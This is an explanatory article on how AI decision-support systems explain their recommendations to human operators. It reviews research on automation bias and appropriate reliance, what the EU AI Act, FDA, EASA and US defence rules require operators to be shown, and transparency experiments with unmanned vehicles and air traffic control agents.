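# Explaining AI recommendations to human operators: reasons, evidence and what the system missed

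## Background: the choice to accept or overrule a recommendation

Software now recommends decisions in many lines of work where a person still makes them. The recommendation may be an action, a plan, a prediction or a classification. The operator, who has authority over the decision, accepts or overrules the recommendation. Dispatchers choose ambulances this way, air traffic controllers choose headings, clinicians choose treatments, and demand planners in supply chains choose how much stock to order. The operator usually answers for the result. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe experts who can override the system and bear final responsibility, a role that the EU's AI Act writes into law for high-risk systems. An explanation is anything the system shows beyond the recommendation to help the operator judge it, such as a sentence of reasons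 or a comparison with a plan the system rejected.

Military mission planners are a recent case. In DASH-2, a US Air Force experiment, software produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the plans would not have worked, and a general told reporters that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. Results improved in a later round. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best system's plans were viable and each took under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. An operator who receives plans from such a system has to find the 3% that are not viable, but on these figures would usually do worse by planning from scratch.

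An invented case shows the difficulty. A relief-supply planner has 120 minutes to deliver a load. Route A takes 60 minutes and route B takes 95. The planning system recommends B because of a six-hour-old report of flooding on A. The planner has since taken a phone call saying that A has reopened, but nobody has entered this into the system. Going by the travel times, both routes meet the deadline, A with 60 minutes to spare and B with 25. If the caller is right, the planner should overrule the system and gain 35 minutes of slack. If the caller meant a different road, the truck may run into flooding.

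### The four outcomes

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or overrule it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct decision | Underreliance: the operator discards a right answer |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance: the error goes through | The operator catches the error |

Appropriate reliance means accepting the right recommendations and overruling the wrong ones, which requires the operator to tell them apart. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system may score well even though they are only complying. Reliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude towards the whole system. An operator short of time may follow a system without trusting it.

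When there are many options, a person who rejects a wrong recommendation must still find the right answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a system that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes and is right 10% of the time. It assists two people who can tell perfectly when it is right, one of whom is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. Both rely on the system almost faultlessly, yet they finish at 82% and 55% because they must classify the picture themselves whenever they reject its answer. Similarly, the relief planner who rejects B gains nothing by sending the truck down a third road that is worse.

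A decision to accept a recommendation can be judged by its outcome or by what the operator could have known at the time. Suppose nobody had telephoned, A had reopened without announcement, and the planner had accepted B. Judged by the result, that would be overreliance, even though it was sensible given what anyone could have known. Fok and Weld call these outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. They prefer the strategy-graded kind, under which an operator should accept a recommendation whenever the system is more likely to be right than the operator is. This seems the fairer way to judge a person's conduct, but counting right and wrong decisions still requires the outcome, and in any one case the operator needs some way to estimate who is more likely to be right.

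### What the rate of acceptance conceals

Organisations can easily record how often operators accept recommendations. The figure says little about how good the decisions are, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between two options, and 80 are right. An operator accepts 90 of the 100 and overrules the other ten. At best, all ten overruled recommendations are wrong, so the operator accepts the 80 right ones, corrects ten wrong ones, and makes 90 correct decisions. At worst, all ten are right, and the operator makes 70 correct decisions with the same 90% acceptance rate.

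For the general result, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share the operator accepts, and *x* the share that are right and that the operator accepts. The other three outcomes follow by subtraction:

- wrong and accepted: *a* − *x*
- right and overruled: *p* − *x*
- wrong and overruled: 1 − *p* − *a* + *x*

With two options, overruling a wrong recommendation yields the right answer, so the share of correct final decisions is *F* = *x* + (1 − *p* − *a* + *x*) = 1 − *p* − *a* + 2*x*. Now *x* cannot exceed the smaller of *a* and *p*, and it cannot fall below *a* + *p* − 1 or below zero. Putting in those limits gives

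|*a* + *p* − 1| ≤ *F* ≤ 1 − |*a* − *p*|.

Schoeffer and colleagues state the same bounds in three cases. They also calculate the expected result for an operator who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones and so accepts both at the same rate: *F* = *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). The figures for a system that is right 80% of the time are as follows:

| Accepted | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy | Expected if the operator cannot tell right from wrong |
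|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% | 68% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% | 74% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An operator who accepts exactly 80 of the 100 looks perfectly matched to the system. The same operator may have accepted all 20 wrong recommendations and thrown out 20 right ones, overrelying and underrelying in equal measure. (Readers who consult Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, an earlier treatment, should recalculate its interval for 90% acceptance of a system that is right 66.7% of the time. The counts give 56.7% to 76.7%.)

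With more than two options, the upper bound stays the same as long as only one answer is right. The lower bound becomes *a* + *p* − 1, or zero if that is negative, because an operator may replace one wrong answer with another. The range of 70% to 90% in the first example does not change.

It follows from the two-option formula that final accuracy equals the system's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the operator overrules a wrong recommendation, minus the share in which the operator overrules a right one. An operator therefore improves on the system only if more than half of the overrides correct errors. People often fall well short of that. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right in 75% of cases. They overruled wrong advice in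 9.7% of trials and right advice in 20.8%, or 30.5% in total. They were right in about 64% of trials, eleven percentage points below what they would have scored by accepting all the advice.

### Automation bias and complacency

Those participants mostly erred by overruling recommendations too often. In operational work, the older worry is that people accept them too readily, and human-factors researchers have two names for this.

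Automation bias is the habit of relying on a system's output instead of looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), in a discussion of hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to errors of commission, where the operator follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. The relief planner who sends the truck down B despite the phone call makes an error of commission. If a bridge on B has closed and the planner never checks because no warning appeared, that is an error of omission.

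*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) uses a working definition of complacency in which a person checks an automated system less often than the task requires and performance suffers. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. This is the case in most control rooms. Complacency is also more likely when the system is reliable, so better software may not solve the problem. As errors become rarer, operators may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

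Experience gives operators limited protection against complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) summarises it, found both in experts as well as novices, and found that training alone does not prevent automation bias. A randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) found automation bias in physicians who made diagnoses with the help of a language model. When software agents ask permission at every step, people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as approval fatigue. An operator's recorded acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the recommendation was right.

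### What an explanation is for

Designers often offer explanations as the remedy without saying what the explanations should achieve. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2012) list seven aims, including persuading people, showing them how the system works and helping them decide well. They warn that a design can succeed at one aim while damaging another. In their experiments with films and cameras, tailoring explanations to the individual made them less useful for judging the items, though it may have left people more satisfied.

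Acceptance is the easiest of these aims to measure and the most misleading. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants written reasons for the advice on car prices. These participants accepted right advice more often than those without reasons (74.6% against 69.9%) but overruled wrong advice about as often (37.7% against 40.0%). Their decisions improved mainly because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Another display showed the model's separate conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. It raised acceptance of right advice by 4.9 percentage points and cut the overruling of wrong advice by 6.1. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, participants still made about two percentage points more correct decisions, a gain too small for the experiment to confirm. If the advice had been right only half the time, the same two shifts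 would have made their decisions slightly worse. In a pilot study of 121 people making loan decisions, Jakubik and colleagues displayed the profit the system predicted for each option. These participants also followed the recommendation more often, especially when it was wrong.

Operators say they want to understand a system's output, but they can understand it and still not use it. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), seafarers rated an assistant's output easy to understand (4.1 out of 5) but were unlikely to change a decision because of it. The researchers simulated the assistant, which may have made it less convincing, and the ratings don't show whether the seafarers were right to keep to their own judgement. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), hospital planners valued the explanations,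 but neither their acceptance of advice nor their confidence changed significantly. More troubling, eye-tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan itself, so the explanation seems to have taken the place of checking the plan.

An operator with authority to overrule a recommendation needs help judging whether it is right in the case at hand, and everything in an explanation should be judged by whether it gives that help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to value an explanation by how much it improves the expected result of the decision. This measure also accounts for some errors being worse than others, which simple counts ignore. In the paper's example, a biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and doing nothing scores ε, a value between the two, so a physician should do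 a biopsy only when the probability of disease exceeds ε. Explanations have a poor record by this standard. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies, about half of which supplied explanations, that found no significant gain in decision quality from them.

They also prove that a perfectly rational operator who already had the system's inputs and output would learn nothing from its explanation, because the system computes the explanation from them. An explanation can still help real operators, who rarely have time to take in every input, by pointing out the one that matters. Operators may also have information the system lacks, as when a clinician can see the patient or a planner has taken a phone call.

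The relief planner could receive several explanations for route B. The screen might show that B is safer and arrives with 25 minutes to spare. This is persuasive, but it gives the planner no reason to connect the recommendation with the phone call. The screen might instead explain that the system rules out any road with an open flood report and then picks the fastest one left. This helps the planner understand the method, and a careful planner might then ask which report was involved and how old it was. Or the screen might show that the system ruled out route A, which takes 60 minutes, because of a flood report filed six hours ago, and that it has no newer information about that road. A planner who has just heard that A is open can immediately see which fact the recommendation depends on, and can call back to confirm that the road is open before the truck leaves.

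## What rules require an operator to be shown

Official rules seldom require a recommendation to come with anything as specific as the dated flood report that helped the relief planner. The most important texts are the EU's AI Act, guidance on clinical software from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposals from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and a US Defense Department directive on weapons. They differ in legal force. The AI Act is binding law, while the FDA guidance describes one way to qualify for an exemption.

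### The EU AI Act

The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some are listed in Annex III, which covers hiring, public benefits and ambulance dispatch, among other uses. Others are part of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification, so a company can't avoid the high-risk label by leaving the final decision to a person. The relief planner's routing software would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, since Annex III has no category for truck routing.

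The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. It uses "operator" for such organisations, not for the person at the screen. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or endanger people.

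The provider must also supply other items, but with qualifiers. It must describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable" and give specifications for the input data "when appropriate". A provider whose system offers no reasons could argue that "where applicable" leaves it with nothing to describe.

These instructions describe the system in general, because the provider writes them before the system has recommended anything. They can include a warning that road reports go out of date, but they cannot show a planner that today's recommendation depends on a report from six hours ago. They also go to the deployer, so whether a dispatcher sees them depends largely on the employer.

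*Article 14*, in the same edition, comes closer to the operator. The provider must deliver the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do the following:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

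Article 14 specifies the operator's power to overrule the system but is vague about the grounds for doing so. Its list mentions interpretation tools only as an example and has no item for the reasons behind a particular recommendation, the options the system rejected or the data it lacked. The whole list applies "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 requires a check only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

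Neither Article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A system already on the market by its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It has told the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and these could fill in much of what the Articles leave open. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

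The Act does use the word "explanations" in *Article 86*, but the right there belongs to people harmed by a decision rather than to operators. Someone harmed by a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a benefit, can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15*, the right does not extend to safety components in road traffic, utilities or critical digital infrastructure.

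An explanation that satisfies Article 86 may be of little use to the operator. Suppose an office tells an applicant that software flagged undeclared income and that a caseworker refused the claim for that reason. The applicant can then see what to contest, but the caseworker needed to know before refusing the claim that the income record came from a database that often mixes up people with the same name.

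The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which on its face has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems are among those it postponed, so whether the right applies yet is open to argument. If it does, the applicant is already entitled to an explanation, but the provider does not yet have to help the caseworker interpret the recommendation.

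### The FDA's guidance on clinical software

US law exempts clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Under the fourth, the developer must intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, suggests how to meet this criterion. The guidance is nonbinding, so developers may take another approach as long as the professional can still review the basis for the recommendations.

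The FDA asks for more than the AI Act does. The software or its labelling should identify the intended users and patients, list the required inputs and their quality, and describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The output should also cover the individual patient, including unknowns such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

In one worked example, software lists treatments for kidney failure. It shows how the patient's details match the criteria in practice guidelines and indicates whether any expected information was absent from the medical record. In another, software suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung disease, based on their age and how many steps they walk each day. It shows the clinician the date of the measurement and flags widely varying readings and days with no step data.

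A routing system built to the same standard would have shown the relief planner how old the flood report was. It would not have mentioned the phone call, because software can report missing information only if it was designed to check for it. The FDA says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", but it gives no method for finding what a developer never thought to include.

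The third criterion, which covers software that supports a professional's judgement, also bears on alternatives. The FDA reads it as requiring software to offer options, ranked or unranked, instead of a single directive. In the guidance's cancer example, the software ranks approved drugs and shows the basis for the ranking. The guidance does not call for the developer to explain why a drug is missing from the list. Since January 2026 the FDA has also chosen not to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, provided that no other would be clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining criteria. In those cases the developer has in effect decided in advance that the clinician has no appropriate alternatives to consider.

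The FDA does not accept an explanation as a safeguard when clinicians have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions, such as an alarm for sepsis or stroke, therefore fails the fourth criterion and remains a regulated device. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason in its guidance, since people under time pressure are less able to consider other information. Software that recommends a treatment pathway for chronic back pain can avoid device regulation, but the same kind of software for acute back pain after an injury cannot.

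The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. Under the guidance, software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours fails the criterion. But in the transcript of a meeting for industry, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official says that not every warning of harm within 24 hours fails, and that an acute-care setting is not decisive on its own. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not defined a time-critical decision. The FDA has at least addressed time pressure. Article 14 lists the same abilities for a dispatcher with 30 seconds to decide as for a recruiter with a week, although it requires providers to fit oversight to the context of use.

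### Aviation and weapons

For most purposes, the AI Act applies to aviation only through aviation's own safety rules. The Omnibus amended seven articles of the EU's aviation safety regulation so that when the Commission makes rules under them about AI safety components, it must take account of the Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14. EASA has started preparing for this with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal provides guidance on AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the framework to each area of aviation.

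EASA separates explainability for the end user from explainability for the software developer, according to Electronics Era's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Safety Critical Systems*. EASA's guidance on machine learning puts the first, "operational explainability", under human factors and the second under AI assurance. The separation is sensible because a chart of which inputs affected a model's output may help an engineer find a fault, but a controller with two aircraft converging needs to know whether the suggested heading keeps them apart. EASA wants end users to receive understandable, reliable and relevant information on how the system produced its result, at a suitable level of detail and at the right time. It largely leaves the company seeking approval to work out what that information is.

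The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapon systems, includes a short provision on interfaces. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. An interface could meet the status requirement by showing that a weapon is tracking a vehicle, without showing why the software classified the vehicle as hostile. Because the directive concerns weapons, it may not cover software that only drafts attack plans for staff to approve, such as the planning tools in the Air Force's DASH experiments.

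### A checklist of required contents

EASA's formula is too general to compare item by item. The other three texts compare as follows:

| What the operator needs | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | FDA guidance, fourth criterion unless noted | Directive 3000.09, interface provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | Required in the instructions | Recommended, with intended users and patients | No item |
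| Reasons for this recommendation | Operator must be able to interpret the output; no express duty to give reasons | How the logic applied to this patient | System status only |
| Alternatives | No item | Options, ranked or unranked (third criterion); no reasons for those left out | No item |
| Data used | Input specifications, "when appropriate" | Required inputs and their quality; relevant patient details | No item |
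| Missing data | No specific item | Missing, corrupted or unexpected values | No item |
| Known limits | Tested accuracy and what may affect it | Validation results, including groups with untested or variable performance | No item |
| Means to overrule | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | Professional makes the final decision; no particular control | Procedures to deactivate functions |

A developer wanting to cover every row would do best to follow the FDA on data and reasons and the AI Act on the means to overrule. General information about a system's limits can matter as much as details of the case. For example, the routing system's manual could state, years before the flood, that the system receives information about road openings only when someone enters it. The relief planner would then have good reason to take the phone call seriously.

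### Whether anyone can use the information

Operators might still accept bad recommendations even if a company supplied everything in the checklist. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also argue that a duty to make people aware of the bias is difficult to enforce. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a manual contains a warning than that a tired dispatcher remembers it. The deployer mostly controls the context, including how many cases each person handles and whether managers question every override.

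Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Omnibus weakened the Act's broader duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now only have to take measures to support its development. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training alone is not a complete answer.

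*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses the known problems of human oversight, such as the complacency that accurate systems encourage. It is unfair to say that the current text doesn't acknowledge these problems, since it names automation bias. The criticism that it doesn't seriously address them is stronger, because the Article's specific response to automation bias is to make people aware of it.

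The best defence of Article 14 is its opening requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system. This seems better read as a requirement about results. On that reading, a provider has not met it if trained users let most of the system's errors through, however complete the manual. But the Article gives no measure of effectiveness. The FDA leaves a similar gap. Its guidance says developers may need usability testing to show that professionals can review a recommendation independently, but at the industry meeting the agency had no specific advice on what testing would show this. EASA told the International Civil Aviation Organization in 2026 that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

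A regulator could ask companies what share of wrong recommendations operators catch under realistic conditions. Without a figure like this, companies will find it easier to document what they showed operators than to show that it helped, and experiments on explanations give little reason to assume that it did.

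## Stating what the system intends, why, and what it expects to happen

Regulation lets developers decide most of what an explanation contains. US Army researchers have drawn up a more specific list of what to include, called the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. An "agent" here is a program or robot that acts or makes recommendations with some independence. The researchers and their colleagues have tested the model on people supervising unmanned vehicles. Their experiments support giving operators a reason for each recommendation, but in one case adding a further detail cancelled most of the benefit.

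### The three levels of the SAT model

The model adapts Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which describes how people keep track of changing surroundings. The theory has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, an air traffic controller perceives two aircraft on a screen, understands that they are converging at the same height, and projects that they will soon be too close.

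*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what an operator needs to know about an agent at three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goal and proposed action. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind that action and the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 covers the outcome the agent projects, the chance of success, and the uncertainty in those projections.

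For the relief-supply planner, the three levels might read as follows. The 90% is invented, like the rest of the case.

| Level | What the operator learns | Message about the relief load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State, goal and proposed action | Load ready. Send it by route B, to arrive within 120 minutes. |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | The system excludes any road with an open flood report. Route A has one, filed six hours ago. B is the fastest road left. |
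| 3 | Projected outcome, chance of success, uncertainty | Arrival in 95 minutes, 25 minutes before the deadline. Chance of arriving on time: 90%, assuming normal traffic. |

Endsley's levels build on one another, since nobody can project the path of an aircraft they haven't noticed. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only levels 1 and 3 of their model, the proposed action and the projected outcome. Those two levels would not be enough for the relief planner, because only level 2 includes the flood report that the phone call contradicts.

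A later review of the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), makes the same point with an agent whose plan satisfies three constraints. An operator who has read the intelligence reports may know that one constraint no longer matters, but can tell the agent to ignore it only if they know the agent is applying it.

Chen and colleagues also say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. An operator who learns more about an unreliable system should trust it less, but several of the experiments report higher trust as though it were a benefit in itself.

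### Plans for teams of unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planning agent offered a top recommendation and a second choice. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. One block provided basic information about the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and another added both the reasoning and the projected outcomes with their uncertainty. The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block.

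The participants, who were college students, were most likely to accept the agent's advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong if they had all three levels. Their workload and response time did not increase. This was encouraging because earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but made the work slower and harder.

The design of the task probably helped. The agent made errors when its model lacked information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. The participants had that information and could compare the agent's reasons with it, much as the relief planner can compare the flood report with the phone call. They also had a second plan, so they did not have to work out a replacement if they rejected the top one.

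*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with a new interface and added projections and uncertainty separately. Mercado and colleagues had added the two together, so nobody could tell which had helped. Participants saw the plan with reasoning alone, with reasoning and projections, or with reasoning, projections and uncertainty. According to the 2018 review, performance was again best with the most information and workload again did not rise, but this time participants took longer to respond as the information increased. The new interface showed most of the added information as text and sliding scales in a separate area below the map, and the review attributes the delay to the extra reading and processing. The delay might matter to an operator with little time, such as a dispatcher who has 30 seconds to decide.

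The case for showing uncertainty is weaker in another experiment that the review describes. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of a small robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each used four versions of its display. Adding projections helped them understand the robot's reasoning and predict what it would do. Adding uncertainty on top of that brought no further gain. The two results may not conflict, because the participants with the robot were mostly monitoring it, while those in the planning experiments had to choose between plans. Knowing how uncertain a forecast is matters more to someone who can act on it. (How best to display a probability, and whether prose does better, is a separate question.)

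Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five studies in this line of work for Australia's defence science agency. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but the highest level of transparency did not always give the best result. Usability results were also inconsistent. Scores rose with reasoning and uncertainty information in the Mercado experiment, but uncertainty information lowered them in an early report of the Stowers experiment. The review is independent, but most of the evidence in it is not, because Chen and Barnes, two of the SAT model's originators, also co-authored the Mercado and Stowers papers and those on the convoy experiments below.

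### The convoy experiments

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with an agent called RoboLeader. Each had 60 participants, with an average age of about 21. Each participant guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from a commander. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route. When the convoy approached one, RoboLeader recommended a detour, and the participant either accepted it or kept to the original route.

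RoboLeader made 18 recommendations over three missions. Twelve were right and six were wrong, which the researchers describe as 66% reliability. A recommendation could be wrong because the hazard had already cleared. The commander told participants by message when this had happened, so they had all the information they needed to choose the correct route without RoboLeader's help.

Wright and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first group received only the recommendation to change route. The second also received the reason, such as "dense fog ahead". The third received the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as "1 hour". In one experiment, the map showed hazards on the planned route only, and the researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe. In the other, the map showed hazards on both routes.

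| Average per participant | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards shown on planned route only** | | | |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected, of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions, of 18 | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| **Hazards shown on both routes** | | | |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
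| Right recommendations rejected, of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions, of 18 | 13.20 | 13.30 | 13.40 |

(Some averages differ slightly in the tables where Wright and colleagues compare the two experiments, but the pattern is the same.)

When participants knew only about the planned route, a short reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds. Participants were not noticeably more likely to reject good advice, and their decisions took no longer. The effect is striking because the reason only repeated what the map already showed. It presumably helped because participants, who also had camera feeds to watch and messages to answer, could easily compare "dense fog" with a message that the fog had lifted.

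Adding the age of the report reversed about 70% of that improvement. The difference between 1.14 and 2.65 wrong acceptances is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.016), although the two groups' total correct decisions did not differ significantly. Participants who saw the age of the report also trusted RoboLeader more, with an average trust score of 61.6 out of 84, against 54.4 for those who saw only the reason. The group that made the best decisions trusted the agent least, which is roughly what the SAT model would predict for an agent that is wrong a third of the time.

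### Why the age of a report did harm

Wright and colleagues' measurements give little support to their expectation that the extra information would overload people. The addition was only one number, the age of the report, which is not much to read. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and participants who saw the age of the report felt, if anything, less time pressure and less frustration than those who saw only the reason.

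Ambiguity is the better explanation, and the one the researchers favour. They told participants that the number showed how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, but not how to use it. If a message reads "dense fog, 1 hour", the fog may still be there or may have lifted. A roadside bomb would not clear by itself in that time. To use the number, participants had to consider how long that kind of hazard lasts and whether the commander's message was more recent. Those who could not decide seem to have left the decision to RoboLeader.

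Deferring when in doubt was also fairly sensible. Participants believed that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route, so an unnecessary detour would do little harm, while rejecting a necessary one could take the convoy into danger. Wright and colleagues call the wrong acceptances complacent behaviour, though some may have been caution. But caution does not explain why people who saw only the reason did so much better, since they had heard the same thing about the detour.

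The experiment did not establish how participants interpreted the number, so none of this is directly confirmed. A dated report may also have made the agent look better informed than it was, which would fit the higher trust scores.

### When operators could see both routes

When the map marked hazards on both routes, the reasons made almost no difference. Participants who received no reason accepted an average of 1.00 wrong recommendation, compared with 3.25 when the map marked hazards only on the planned route. Marking both routes had already prevented most of the errors that the reasons prevented with the other map. Participants again accepted more wrong recommendations when they were given the age of the report (1.50 against 0.90), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

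Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm from badly chosen explanations. The extra information did reduce wrong acceptances, but it mostly replaced overreliance with underreliance. Participants rejected between three and four of the 12 good recommendations, compared with about one previously. An operator who accepted every recommendation would have made 12 correct decisions out of 18. Participants with hazards shown on both routes made a little over 13, while those who saw one route and a reason made nearly 16.

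That may be a bad trade-off, because anyone who wrongly rejected a detour kept the convoy on a route it should have left. Participants probably did so because they could now see a hazard on the detour, which gave them a concrete reason to refuse it even when the planned route was worse. RoboLeader's messages in this experiment listed every hazard with a weight of high, medium or low, but this was not enough to help participants compare the two routes. They also took longer to decide, 11 to 12.5 seconds compared with about eight. The experiments used different participants and differed in message length as well as in the map, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each.

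The added detail may also have affected the participants' other work. In the experiment with both routes, those who saw the age of each report spotted an average of 40 threats on the camera feeds, compared with 48 for those who saw only the reasons. The difference was borderline statistically significant.

Reasons seemed to help some people more than others. In the same experiment, participants who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught more wrong recommendations than high scorers, but only if they received reasons. The 2018 review suggests adjusting the amount of explanation to the individual. The evidence is thin, since questionnaire scores did not predict this difference when participants saw hazards on only one route.

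### Air traffic controllers and "relevant aircraft"

Air traffic controllers, unlike students in a simulated convoy, have professional standards to apply to an agent's advice. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports early findings from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Controllers commented aloud while watching two agents direct simulated traffic.

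One agent, Hawk, follows rules and plans only its next instruction. The other, Falcon, plans for many aircraft together. For a chosen aircraft, the display highlighted the "relevant aircraft", those that limit where it can safely and efficiently go. Aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, and Hawk marks as relevant any aircraft that might break this limit. Falcon starts with the aircraft that affect the chosen one, adds the aircraft that affect those, and optimises all their plans jointly. Falcon's display drew these plans as lines on the map. A scrolling list showed recent instructions from either agent.

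In SAT terms, the relevant aircraft are level 2 information and the planned paths combine levels 1 and 3. Procter and colleagues chose both after discussions with controllers, because they match how controllers already think about traffic.

The highlighting let controllers identify a specific fault. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers saw that the faster aircraft was catching up at only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". At that speed it would take 25 minutes to close a five-nautical-mile gap. They concluded that Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another. Without the highlighting, they could have seen that Hawk's instructions were odd but would have had to guess which aircraft had prompted them.

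The display helped less when Hawk kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. The controllers could tell that this was excessive but could not work out why Hawk was doing it. Falcon's complete plans were useful, but there was "a lot to interpret", and controllers found the simpler agent easier to follow.

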